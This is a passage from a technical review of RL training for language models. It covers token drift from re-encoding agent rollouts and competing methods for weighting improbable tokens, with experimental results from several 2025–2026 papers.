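1. The policy samples two tokens, *T* + *he*.
2. The inference server decodes them and returns only the text *The*.
3. The trainer encodes the stored text and gets the single token *The*.
4. The trainer computes the loss on that token, using the advantage that the rollout earned with *T* + *he*.

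Suppose the policy gives *The* a probability of 0.9 and *T* a probability of 0.01, and it samples *T* in a rollout with an advantage of +1. Training on the sampled tokens would raise the score of *T* by 0.99 and lower that of *The* by 0.90. After re-encoding, the update instead raises *The* by 0.10 and lowers *T* by 0.01, so both scores move in the wrong direction. Every later token also has a slightly different context from when it was sampled.

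The usual correction for numerical mismatch does not help here. It reweights each token by the ratio of its probabilities in the training and sampling engines, but the sampling engine never recorded a probability for choosing *The*.

Simple training loops avoid the bug because they get the token IDs directly from the inference engine. The bug mainly affects agents, which call tools such as a search engine or a command line over many turns. Most agent programs exchange messages with the model as text, through interfaces that used to return only strings.

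### Three sources, of which one keeps the text

The vLLM post lists three sources of drift. The first is that the same text can be tokenized in many ways. For example, a policy may generate *HAVING* as *H* + *AVING*, while the encoder returns *HAV* + *ING*.

The second is the rewriting of tool calls. The agent program parses a call into a data object and later turns the object back into text, often with small changes. In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), the model writes a call without spaces after colons and commas, and the rewritten version includes them. Prime Intellect, which also develops RL software, lists reordered fields and omitted empty blocks as other changes. Some parsers also repair invalid calls, which removes the model's mistakes from the training data, so training can't correct them.

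The third source is the chat template, the program that turns a list of messages into one string with markers for each speaker. Two frameworks may use different templates for the same model. A template can also render an old message differently once new messages follow it. LMSYS describes templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 that delete any reasoning the model wrote before the latest user message. Some agent programs label terminal output as a user message, so each new output makes the template delete more of the policy's reasoning.

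Dong and Qin checked which of these changes preserve the text. Reapplying a template preserved it in only two of six constructed cases, and rewriting a tool call preserved it in none of nine. They found no case in which the tokens changed but the text stayed the same. So tool calls and templates mostly cause drift by changing the text, and experiments that hold the text fixed provide little evidence about how harmful this drift is.

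Drift can also occur where a model's text meets a tool's output, because encoding the two together may merge characters across the boundary. Dong and Qin found this at only 19 of 8,564 boundaries in annotated solutions to GSM8K problems.

### Models can read unusual tokenizations

Drift that changes the tokens but keeps the text would be harmless if models treated every tokenization of a text alike. They come fairly close to this when reading prompts. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and Ahia, 2025) tested instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks with prompts in non-canonical tokenizations. The models kept up to 93.4% of their performance with randomly chosen tokenizations and up to 90.8% with one token per character. Performance fell as the tokenization moved further from the canonical one.

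Some unusual tokenizations helped. Splitting text into characters improved results on string manipulation and code understanding by up to 14%, and grouping digits from the right improved arithmetic on large numbers by 33%.

Base models, which have had no training after pretraining, also interpreted the text correctly but treated the odd tokens as misspellings. They tried to imitate the supposed mistakes, and their output gradually became nonsense, while post-trained models kept writing fluently.

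Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, traced how this robustness develops in OLMo-2-7B. On programming problems with retokenized prompts, the model improved gradually during pretraining and sharply with supervised fine-tuning, but the final RL stage added little. During pretraining, its internal states for retokenized prompts moved closer to those for the canonical tokenization in every layer examined except the last, where the average displacement grew. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that robustness also varies by language.

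A model's ability to read alternative tokenizations of the same text limits how much a re-encoded history affects its predictions of later tokens. But a policy update also depends on the probability the model assigns to each token, and a model can process *T* + *he* correctly while almost never generating it.

### Comparing two updates on the same rollouts

Dong and Qin measured how far a change of tokenization moves an update. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on three-digit addition. For each measurement they started from one checkpoint and computed three separate updates:

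1. An update on eight rollouts with the tokens as sampled.
2. An update on the same eight rollouts, with some tokens split in two, such as *The* into *T* + *he*.
3. An update on eight different rollouts from the same task, with the tokens as sampled.

The first two updates use the same prompts, texts, rewards and advantages. Each consists of four steps with the AdamW optimiser, and the researchers cleared its stored information about earlier gradients beforehand. In most experiments they trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model, and not the original weights.

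The distance between two updates U and V is the length of their difference divided by their average length:

c = ‖U − V‖ / ½(‖U‖ + ‖V‖)

It is 0 for identical updates, about 1.41 for perpendicular ones of equal length, and 2 for opposite ones. The main result is the ratio

R = (mean distance between updates 1 and 2) / (mean distance between updates 1 and 3)

An R of 1 means that changing the tokenization changes the update as much as replacing the batch does. This is a large change, because two batches of only eight rollouts give quite different updates. Their average distance was 1.160, and their cosine similarity was 0.308.

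Splitting one random token per rollout, about one token in 25, gave R = 0.556, which corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.8. The two updates therefore still pointed in mostly the same direction.

R rose with the share of tokens split in all four models that Dong and Qin tested on addition:

| Model | 3% of tokens split | 10% | About a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.475 | 0.730 | 0.945 |
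| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The Llama model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, compared with about 152,000 for the Qwen models, but it also differs from them in many other ways, so its lower R values don't show an effect of vocabulary size. Among the Qwen models, which share a vocabulary, R did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

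### Why a few splits have a large effect

R only doubles with eleven times as many splits, so the first few splits have the largest effect. The optimiser is part of the reason, because the first AdamW step after a reset moves every weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient, and this exaggerates small changes. When Dong and Qin compared the plain gradients instead, R fell from 0.475 to 0.344 at the lowest share of splits and rose slightly, to 0.972, at the highest.

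The formula for the score gradient suggests another reason. If the policy gives each of 25 tokens a probability of 0.98, the gradient on each token's own score is only 0.02, or 0.5 in total. Splitting one of these tokens creates a first piece that may be common in the vocabulary but that the policy would almost never write in this context. The gradient on that piece's score alone is nearly 1. Dong and Qin did not test this explanation.

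The position of the split mattered too. Splitting the earliest possible token in each rollout gave R = 0.715, and splitting the latest gave 0.433. An early split changes the context of more tokens, but this can't be the whole explanation, because R still differed between early, random and late splits when the same share of tokens came after the first split. Early and late tokens may also differ in identity and probability.

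Training all the weights instead of adapters reduced the average R over six shares of splits from 0.764 to 0.511. Dong and Qin also compared five training objectives that differ in how they weight tokens and use probability ratios. The distance c between the two updates remained substantial under all five. With adapters, it ranged from 0.883, for an objective that sums the log-probabilities in a rollout, to 0.972. GRPO's objective without the KL penalty gave 0.956.

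### Whether the effect adds up

A large effect on single updates could still cancel out over many batches. To test this, Dong and Qin took the difference d between updates 1 and 2 for each batch and computed

ρ = (mean dot product of d from two different batches) / (mean squared length of d)

If the differences had nothing in common, ρ would be about zero. It was 0.026 with 3% of tokens split, 0.067 with 10% and 0.145 with a third. For the difference between updates 1 and 3, ρ was 0.011. Splitting only the earliest token in each rollout gave 0.160. With a third of tokens split, training all the weights lowered ρ from 0.145 to 0.050.

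These values look small, but a shared direction accumulates faster than noise. The sum of N differences has a squared length of about

N‖d‖² (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The shared part outweighs the rest once N exceeds 1 + 1/ρ, which is about 8 batches for ρ = 0.145 and about 40 for ρ = 0.026. R should also be higher with larger batches, because averaging reduces noise but not a shared direction. Dong and Qin predict that R for one random split per rollout would double at about 652 rollouts per batch, but they did not test this.

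Each calculation used differences from a single checkpoint. Later checkpoints also had a shared direction, with ρ just above 0.09 after 32 and 64 warm-up updates, but nobody has measured whether the direction is the same across checkpoints. If it changes as the model learns, the effects could still cancel over a full run.

### A proof for two-character strings

All five objectives left a gap between the two updates. Dong and Qin prove that, for a simple kind of policy, no weighting of the tokens can close it.

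Two policies generate the strings *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* using different tokenizers. The coarse tokenizer has one token for each string, and its policy is a single table of four scores. The fine tokenizer has one token for each character, and its policy has three tables, one for the first character, one for the second character after *a*, and one for the second character after *b*. Both policies start with the same probabilities for the four strings.

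Suppose the policy samples *ab*. A gradient step adds λ(1 − p) to the score of the sampled token and subtracts λp from every other score in the same table, where p is each token's own probability. Here λ combines all the factors a training algorithm might multiply the step by, including the advantage, the learning rate, a length correction or the effect of clipping.

In the coarse policy, the scores of *ba* and *bb* fall by λ times their probabilities. The ratio between them therefore changes:

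Δ log(P(ba)/P(bb)) = λ(P(bb) − P(ba))

In the fine policy, this ratio depends only on the table for characters after *b*. The sampled string doesn't use that table, so the ratio stays the same whatever weights the algorithm uses. If *ba* and *bb* have different probabilities, the policies can agree only if λ = 0 in the coarse one. The coarse policy then doesn't change, so the fine policy can match it only if it doesn't change either.

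The following example uses λ = 1 in all tables.

| String | Before | After a coarse step | After a fine step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| *ab* (sampled) | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| *ba* | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| *bb* | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

At first *ba* is four times as probable as *bb*. The fine step keeps this ratio, while the coarse step reduces it to about three. Smaller or larger weights in the fine policy would change the other numbers but not this ratio.

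The exception is when *ba* and *bb* are equally probable, as in a uniform start. Suitable weights then make the two steps agree exactly. But a training rule has to work from any starting point, and if a rule varies smoothly with the starting probabilities and always makes the policies agree, its weights must be zero everywhere.

A more modest aim would be to raise the probability of the sampled string equally under both tokenizations. Dong and Qin studied this with a simplified step that raises only the scores of sampled tokens. A token with probability p then gains about w(p)(1 − p) in log-probability, where w is its weight. For a token and its pieces to gain the same total, this expression must turn products of probabilities into sums, as a logarithm does. The only continuous solution, up to a constant factor, is

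w(p) = −log p / (1 − p)

In simulations this weighting left the probabilities of all the strings together further apart than the other weightings they tried.

With a positive λ, both steps make *ab* more likely, but they differ in how they change the probabilities of strings that the policy did not sample. The proof therefore does not show that either tokenization is wrong. The result also depends on each context having a separate table. In a neural network, all contexts share weights, so training on the character after *a* also changes the predictions after *b*. For real models, the evidence is still the comparison of the five objectives.

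### How often real rollouts change

The experiments split at least 3% of tokens. To see how often a carelessly built training system would change tokens, Dong and Qin sampled 2,048 rollouts for each model and task, decoded them and encoded them again. The table gives the percentage of rollouts in which at least one token changed.

| Model | Addition | GSM8K | GSM8K with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
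| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20 | 4.05 | 5.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Even for Qwen2.5-0.5B, an affected rollout differed in only a few tokens. No setting had more than 0.08% of its tokens changed, less than 1/35 of the smallest share in the splitting experiments. If 5.18% of rollouts are affected, about a third of batches of eight would contain at least one. With Qwen3-8B, most batches of ordinary size would contain none.

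Encoding the text also mostly merged tokens instead of splitting them. Of 274 stretches of text with different tokens, 201 had fewer tokens after encoding, as when *T* + *he* becomes *The*. Another 65 had the same number with different boundaries, and only 8 had more. Splitting adds an improbable token to the update, whereas merging removes one that the policy sampled. Dong and Qin could not test merges at comparable rates because the rollouts had too few places to merge tokens. In the batches with a merge, the effect per changed token was of the same order of magnitude as for splitting.

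### Effects on training runs

To test whether a different tokenization affects final accuracy, Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on GSM8K. Each pair started from the same Qwen2.5-0.5B checkpoint and used the same 768 rollouts in the same order for 300 updates. One model trained on the sampled tokens, and the other on a version with 10% of them split. Both kept learning from the initial rollouts instead of sampling new ones, so this was not ordinary online RL.

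The model trained on the sampled tokens finished ahead in 14 of the 18 pairs. A result at least this lopsided, in either direction, would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the size of the effect is uncertain and could be zero. Runs that differed only in the order of the rollouts also varied widely. Their paired differences had a standard deviation of 9.9 points, which gives a standard error of about 2.3 for 18 pairs.

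Before the experiment, Dong and Qin registered a rule to drop any pair in which the model trained on the sampled tokens finished below 10% accuracy. Applying it removes two pairs and raises the average lead of the sampled tokens to 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. But the rule favours the sampled tokens, because it drops a pair when the model trained on them collapses but keeps the pair when the other model does. Both dropped pairs had favoured the split tokens, by about 9 points on average. Dong and Qin therefore report the result for all 18 pairs first, although this departs from their registered plan.

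Their earlier, unplanned runs also favored the sampled tokens, which won 82 of 112 comparisons and lost 25. They won 15 of 16 addition runs with at least 20% of tokens split, with a median lead of 8.2 points. Heavy splitting probably does hurt, but it changes hundreds of times more tokens than re-encoding did in the audit.

In *AT2PO*, Zong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce Tree-GRPO, an agent training method that branches rollouts into a tree, on Qwen3 models. Training often collapsed very early. The published code decoded each response into text, appended the tool's output as a string, and re-encoded the whole conversation before the update. They compared this procedure on Qwen3-4B with one that kept the sampled tokens, using questions that require several searches. With the sampled tokens, entropy and gradient size stayed stable and training did not collapse. They give no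 accuracy figures for this comparison.

Zong and colleagues attribute the collapse to drift. If they are right, ordinary re-encoding probably was not the only cause, because it almost always reproduced the sampled tokens for the Qwen3 models in Dong and Qin's audit. Changes to the text may also have contributed. Qwen3's chat template can insert an empty reasoning block before a tool call and remove it once the tool has replied. But the description of the Tree-GRPO code mentions only joined strings, so it is unclear whether the template was involved. Tree-GRPO did not collapse on Qwen2.5-7B, although it scored below plain GRPO there.

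Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a far larger model, with 122 billion parameters, to use a command line in tasks that can take more than 300 tool calls. They kept the sampled tokens and also made the training engine use the same experts (specialised parts of the network) that the sampling engine chose for each token. Together, these two techniques cut the average gap in log-probability between sampling and training from 0.021 to 0.013, or from about 2.1% to 1.3% of a token's probability. *T1* does not report the effect of each technique alone, so the contribution of keeping the sampled tokens is unknown.

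### Keeping the sampled tokens

The remedy is called token-in, token-out. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) sums it up in the rule "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The training program keeps every sampled token in a list. It may decode a copy to see which tool the model is calling, but the next turn continues from the list. When the tool returns a result, the program encodes only that result and appends it. It also records which tokens came from the model, since only those should enter the loss.

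This works only if the inference server returns token IDs, an option vLLM added in version 0.10.2. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete rollout service that sends the trainer tokens instead of text.

The program also needs the markers that the chat template puts around a tool's reply. To find them, Hugging Face's method renders a dummy conversation with and without the reply and takes the difference. This works only if adding the reply leaves everything before it unchanged. Of 19 model families tested, 18 met this condition, and Qwen3 needed a change to one line of its template.

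Other details need a fix for each model. Qwen3 stops generating just before a line break that its template includes, so LMSYS's software adds the missing token. GLM-4.7 ends its turn with a marker that predicts who will speak next. If the prediction is wrong, the software has to replace the marker and exclude it from the loss.

Keeping the tokens is harder when an agent program edits its own history. Many coding agents replace old turns with a summary when the conversation gets too long. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last such edit as a fixed prompt and training only on what follows. This keeps the update correct but may leave only a few hundred tokens, out of tens of thousands, to learn from.

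Some systems let the agent program send text and restore the original tokens afterwards. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, point out that this can create a new mismatch. If the model saw *The* in its history when it wrote the next turn, replacing it with *T* + *he* for training changes the context of that turn. T1 does this in some cases. Yang, Shi and colleagues report zero drift across 1,402 training samples, but their measure counts only tokens that enter the loss at their own position, not changes to the context of later tokens.

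The alternatives described by He, Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem at other costs:

| Method | Context matches what the model saw? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Put the original tokens back into later prompts | Not always | Trains some turns in a changed context |
| Train on each turn separately | Yes | Processes the history again for every turn |
| Join turns only where the tokens match exactly | Yes | Breaks some rollouts into several samples |
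| Store shared history once, as a tree | Yes | Needs much more complicated training code |

Training on each turn separately takes a lot of compute. In a task with 40 turns of equal length, the trainer would process 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 turns' worth of text instead of 40. LMSYS estimates a roughly tenfold difference for typical programming tasks with 30 to 50 turns.

Agent Lightning v1.0 joins a rollout's turns into a single sample where it can. In a run that trained a programming agent, only 36% of rollouts remained a single sample, and the average rollout produced 2.4 samples. Drift, summaries and helper agents all caused splits, but the share due to each is unknown.

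Splitting rollouts into multiple samples can distort the advantages. Suppose a successful rollout with a reward of 1 becomes three samples, while a failed one with a reward of 0 stays whole. Averaging over rollouts gives a baseline of 0.5, but averaging over samples gives 0.75. Before any division by the standard deviation, the successful rollout's advantage is then 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the failed one's is −0.75 instead of −0.5.

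He, Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling rollouts that had broken up, using the same tokens in each. Computing advantages per sample gave a best validation score of 35.0%, and computing them per rollout gave 33.1%. When they also gave every rollout the same total weight in the loss, the score rose to 38.2%.

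## Training experiments on improbable tokens

By the formula for the score gradient, a sampled token's own score gets about ten times as large a push when the token's probability is 1% as when it is 90%. Researchers disagree about whether to weaken or mask these large pushes or to protect or strengthen them, and both sides report better models.

### How far improbable tokens dominate

Yang and colleagues measured the effect while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the model has to work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. They sorted the sampled tokens into four bands by probability, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and computed separate updates from the lowest and highest bands.

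An update on the lowest band alone changed the probabilities of all tokens in much the same way as the full update did. The probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more when the update used only the lowest band than when it used only their own band. The full update was meant to make all tokens in responses with a positive advantage more likely, but slightly fewer than half of those above 0.75 became more likely. Other tokens' gradients evidently affect these tokens more than their own gradients do. The measurements come from single steps of plain gradient descent on ten batches, whereas the training runs used AdamW.

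Training still needs the probable tokens. When Yang and colleagues masked them, GRPO did much worse.

### Giving improbable tokens less weight

Yang and colleagues propose two remedies. Advantage Reweighting multiplies each token's advantage by a factor that depends on its probability p:

A′ = (αp + 1 − α) A

With α = 0.3, a token with 1% probability keeps about 70% of its advantage, and a token with 90% probability keeps 97%. The update to the improbable token's own score is then about seven times as large as the update to the probable token's, compared with about ten times without this weighting.

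Lopti, short for low-probability token isolation, trains first on tokens with a probability of at most 0.5, then on the rest. If the first pass wrongly lowers the probability of a probable token in a good response, that token's factor of 1 − p grows, so the second pass corrects it more strongly. Reversing the order did worse than GRPO, and training eventually collapsed.

With Qwen2.5-3B on the puzzles, Advantage Reweighting improved on GRPO's score by 35.9%, Lopti by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. The gains were largest on puzzles with many characters. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

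| Training problems | GRPO | Advantage Reweighting | Lopti |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 57,000 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.7 |

Yang and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so these differences of about a point could be noise. The best α for mathematics was only 0.1, which takes at most 10% off any token's advantage, so a large effect would be surprising.

*Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later found no gain from the released implementation when it was applied to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Average accuracy on competition mathematics was 11.8%, 18.3% and 28.9%, respectively, compared with 12.2%, 18.5% and 29.1% for GRPO.

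### Masking one token in ten thousand

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *STAPO*, go after a much smaller group. They define a spurious token as one that contributes almost nothing to a correct answer but receives a large positive update because the whole response earned a reward. A program can't check what a token contributed, so in practice the method masks a token if it meets three conditions:

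- The response has a positive advantage.
- The token's probability is below 0.002.
- The entropy at that position is among the lowest 80% in the batch, which Liu and colleagues treat as a sign that the policy was confident.

In one example, the policy wrote "Here is a Python calculation", although it gave *calculation* a probability of 0.01% and *code* 52%. The mask removed roughly one token in 10,000.

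Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average percent accuracy over six benchmarks. The 80/20 method trains only on the 20% of tokens at the most uncertain positions. JustRL is the same algorithm as STAPO, but without the mask. The last two columns show results from sampling at a lower temperature and without the least probable tokens.

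| Model | GRPO | 80/20 | JustRL | STAPO | JustRL, cautious | STAPO, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 30.5 | 33.6 | 29.2 | 38.2 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| 8B | 56.2 | 57.6 | 50.7 | 58.8 | 56.1 | 59.9 |
| 14B | 60.7 | 60.8 | 55.7 | 64.4 | 67.1 | 68.7 |

STAPO's reported average gain of 7.13% is the mean of its relative leads over the best rival at each size (13.5%, 2.0% and 5.9%). The average lead is 3.1 percentage points.

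The comparison with JustRL isolates the effect of the mask. STAPO scores 8 to 9 points higher than JustRL under full sampling, but only 1.6 to 3.8 points higher under cautious sampling. Without the mask, entropy often exploded, so the policy presumably put more probability on poor tokens, many of which a cautious sampler avoids. Much of the mask's benefit therefore seems to come from keeping probability out of the tail of the distribution.

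Gradient size doesn't explain why so few tokens would matter. A very improbable token has a longer score gradient if the policy was confident of another token, but only by a factor of at most 1.41, according to bounds that Yang and colleagues proved. If the average token's gradient were 0.1|A| long, tokens that make up 0.01% of the total would contribute at most about 0.14% of the summed length. Any large effect would have to build up over many updates.

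The mask also has to be narrow. Masking improbable tokens in all contexts did worse than the baseline at every model size. On the smallest model, raising the probability threshold from 0.002 to 0.2 lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 17.4% to 7.2%.

Some of the masked tokens show how text that a verifier ignores can still be rewarded. One policy wrote *struckuser* after its boxed answer, and another put "5 agony" inside the box. Both responses had positive advantages, so ordinary GRPO would have made the nonsense more likely along with the rest of each response.

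### Protecting improbable tokens

Huang and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that RL eliminates useful improbable tokens. During GRPO training, the policy gradually stopped sampling words such as *wait* and *perhaps* when they had low probability. It still wrote them, but mostly where it was already confident, so they no longer started new lines of reasoning. An entropy bonus didn't fix this, and it made the policy sample irrelevant words such as *cost* more often.

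Their remedy, Lp-Reg, relies on the observation that useful improbable words tend to have a higher probability than irrelevant ones. At each position it builds a filtered copy of the policy's distribution, dropping every token with less than 2% of the top token's probability and rescaling the rest. A KL penalty then pulls the policy toward this copy, but only if the sampled token meets three conditions:

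- It is among the least probable 1% of tokens in the batch (0.5% for the larger model).
- It survived the filter.
- It belongs to a response with a negative advantage.

The penalty becomes large when the policy's probability for a token approaches zero but the copy's does not. It therefore counteracts the updates that lower the probability of *wait* whenever that token appears in a failed response.

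Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics with either one or eight updates per batch of rollouts. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks, in percent.

| Method | One update per rollout | Eight updates per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.4 | 51.1 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 50.4 | not reported |
| 80/20 | 57.5 | 55.9 |
| KL-Cov | not reported | 57.3 |
| Lp-Reg | 60.2 | 57.1 |

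Lp-Reg led by 2.7 points with one update and matched KL-Cov with eight. On Qwen2.5-32B, it led by 1.8 points with one update and trailed the best other method by 0.9 points with eight. These comparisons use each method's best score during training, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate.

Removing the filter made entropy explode and accuracy collapse. Applying the same penalty to the 1% of tokens at the most uncertain positions, instead of the least probable 1%, didn't help. Those positions mostly held function words and formatting.

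### Giving improbable tokens more weight

Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, tested the effect of preventing the policy from sampling improbable tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit and no KL penalty. During rollouts, the sampler drew only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reached a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.95 reduced accuracy substantially, and lower values reduced it further.

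This filter is far stricter than Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning. At a threshold of 0.95, a policy that gives one token a probability of 0.96 can only sample that token. The experiment shows that training rollouts need to include the tokens this filter removes, but it doesn't show how much weight their gradients should have.

To test the weight, the researchers reversed the idea behind Advantage Reweighting:

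A′ = (1 + α(1 − p)) A

With α = 0.2, a very improbable token gets 20% more weight than one with probability 1. The experiments compared both schemes on three sets of competition problems. The last column gives the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

| Weight of improbable tokens | Average accuracy (%) | Solved within 16 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (DAPO) | 42.1 | 57.9 |
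| Lower (Advantage Reweighting) | 43.1 | 53.6 |
| Higher | 43.8 | 62.3 |

Two opposite changes to the weighting both improved average accuracy, by 1.0 and 1.6 points. Either the weighting matters little for accuracy, or each scheme helps for some other reason. The effect on repeated attempts is larger and in the expected direction, since a policy that reinforces its unusual choices should produce more varied solutions. However, the runs with Advantage Reweighting used a lower clipping limit, 1.24 instead of 1.28, because training was unstable at 1.28, and a lower limit also reduces exploration.

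### Does the number of updates explain the clash?

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) offers an explanation based on how many updates a trainer makes on each batch of rollouts. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that sampled the tokens, so training becomes increasingly off-policy. Yang and colleagues made two updates per batch, while the 80/20 method, which favours uncertain positions and thus often improbable tokens, used 16.

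The argument starts from the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability at sampling. If a token's score shifts by a small amount Δz, its log-probability shifts by about (1 − p)Δz. The variance of the ratio is therefore roughly

κ² (1 − p)²

where κ measures how far the scores have drifted. Measurements during training gave an exponent of 1.90 ± 0.14, close to the predicted 2.

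Suppose κ is 0.3 and the ratios follow a normal distribution. About half of the tokens with a probability of 1% would then have a ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, compared with practically none of the tokens with a probability of 90%. Clipping removes the gradient for many of the tokens outside the range, depending on the sign of the advantage. With few updates per rollout, improbable tokens dominate the gradient, and reducing their contribution should help. With many updates, clipping has already removed the gradient for many of them, and reducing the contribution of the rest should hurt. In measurements on Qwen2.5-7B, probable tokens did replace improbable ones as the main contributors to the gradient as training became more off-policy.

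The same paper has data we can use to test this explanation. It compares DAPO with AR-Lopti, the released implementation of the remedies from Yang and colleagues, at 2 and 16 updates per rollout. Countdown is the arithmetic puzzle, and the table questions come from the HiTab dataset. Scores are in percent.

| Task and Qwen2.5 model | DAPO, 2 updates | AR-Lopti, 2 updates | DAPO, 16 updates | AR-Lopti, 16 updates |
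|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 38.7 | 33.4 | 36.0 | 26.5 |
| Countdown, 3B | 73.3 | 65.8 | 74.4 | 57.4 |
| Table questions, 3B | 44.3 | 45.5 | 44.0 | 43.3 |
| Table questions, 7B | 68.4 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 66.6 |

In three of the four rows, AR-Lopti does worse relative to DAPO when there are more updates, as the explanation predicts. By the same explanation, it should have helped with two updates, but in mathematics it trailed DAPO by 5.3 points. The name suggests that the runs combined both remedies, which Yang and colleagues advise against for mathematics, and this may be why it trailed. The 80/20 method also fell short of the prediction. In mathematics it narrowed its gap to DAPO with 16 updates, but still trailed by about a point.

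Results from other groups only partly fit this explanation. Lv and colleagues made eight updates per rollout and found no benefit from weakening improbable tokens, while Huang, Meng and colleagues made 16 and found a benefit from strengthening them. Both findings fit the explanation. The Lp-Reg results fit it less well, because the method's lead was clearest with one update per rollout, where clipping never acts and improbable tokens should dominate most.

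The paper's own remedy, ACPO, is also hard to reconcile with the idea that improbable tokens need restraint when training is nearly on-policy. ACPO sorts tokens into five bands by probability and widens the clipping range for bands whose ratios vary more, which are usually the improbable ones. In mathematics, it beat DAPO by 1.2 points with two updates and by 2.7 with 16. The number of updates probably affects how harmful weakening improbable tokens is, but it doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

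### Success, failure and context

Part of the disagreement disappears once successful and failed responses are considered separately. The methods change the pushes on an improbable token as follows.

| Method | Upward push after success | Downward push after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Reweighting | Weaker | Weaker |
| STAPO | Removed in confident contexts | Unchanged |
| Lp-Reg | Unchanged | Opposed if the token is plausible |
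| Higher weight | Stronger | Stronger |

Advantage Reweighting and Lp-Reg both reduce the penalty on the token *wait* after a failed response, even though they seem to rest on opposite views. This shared effect could help explain why each can perform well with few updates per rollout, but nobody has tested that explanation by applying Advantage Reweighting only to failed responses.

STAPO and Lp-Reg hardly conflict, because they act on responses with opposite advantages and select different contexts. STAPO masks only tokens with probability below 0.002. Lp-Reg would treat such a token as plausible only if the top token's probability were below 0.1. The entropy would then be at least 2.3 nats, and STAPO would be unlikely to class such a distribution as confident. Liu and colleagues list *Wait* among the words they mask most often, but the word can mark a useful change of direction or be an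 accident, depending on its position.

Lv and colleagues build this dependence on context into a single measure, the Relative Surprisal Index:

RSI = 1 + log p / H

H is the entropy at the token's position. A token with a probability of 1% has an RSI of −3.6 if the entropy is 1 nat and −8.2 if it is 0.5 nats, so the same probability counts as more surprising where the entropy is lower. The method trains only on tokens with an RSI between −6 and an upper limit of 0.8 to 0.95, which excludes very predictable tokens. It would drop *calculation* in the STAPO example because that token's RSI is about −7.

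Average accuracy rose by 2.1, 3.3 and 2.2 points over GRPO for the three model sizes. Removing only the surprising tokens gave 0.5 points on the smallest model and 0.6 on the middle one, so most of the gain depended on removing predictable tokens as well. The upper limit differed between models, and when all three used a limit of 0.9, the gains were 0.5, 3.3 and 0.1 points.

### Improbable in context, not rare in the vocabulary

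Hardly any of this evidence concerns rare vocabulary entries. Yang and colleagues' lowest band includes every token sampled at a probability below 0.25, and Lopti's first pass includes every token up to 0.5. The words that Huang and colleagues protect are common English words. Huang, Meng and colleagues list the tokens whose probability RL raised most, including *combine*, *simplify*, *wait* and *step*.

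The full title of *STAPO* refers to "rare spurious tokens", but the examples show that "rare" means rarely sampled in that context. Its appendix prints 20 masked tokens:

| Kind | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 7 | *calculation*, *between*, *Now* |
| Single digits | 6 | *3*, *5*, *9* |
| Symbols and punctuation | 5 | minus sign, colon |
| Short fragments | 2 | *tr*, *y* |

In the examples, the policy wrote *between* where *among* was the likely choice, and a 9 where a 2 almost always follows. Some of these tokens are mistakes and others are harmless variations, but none looks like an under-trained token. The examples are only a selection, so a few under-trained tokens may also have been masked.

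All six studies sort tokens by probability, entropy or a combination of the two, and none reports separate results for tokens that are rare in the training corpus. To test whether rarity in the corpus affects updates, researchers could take a model with public training data, count how often each vocabulary entry occurs in that data, and compare updates for common and rare entries that have the same probability in context.

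All six studies trained only Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, which share a vocabulary. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and the rest were logic puzzles and table questions. The rewards came from rules that checked the answers. The results therefore don't show how a reward model would treat the same tokens, or whether the best thresholds carry over to another tokenizer.

They might not, because the tokenizer can affect whether STAPO masks a word. A word with a probability of 0.0015 as a single token falls below STAPO's threshold of 0.002. If another tokenizer splits the word into two pieces with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.05, the word's total probability is the same, but both pieces are above the threshold, so STAPO doesn't mask them.

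## Tests of reward models on unusual token sequences

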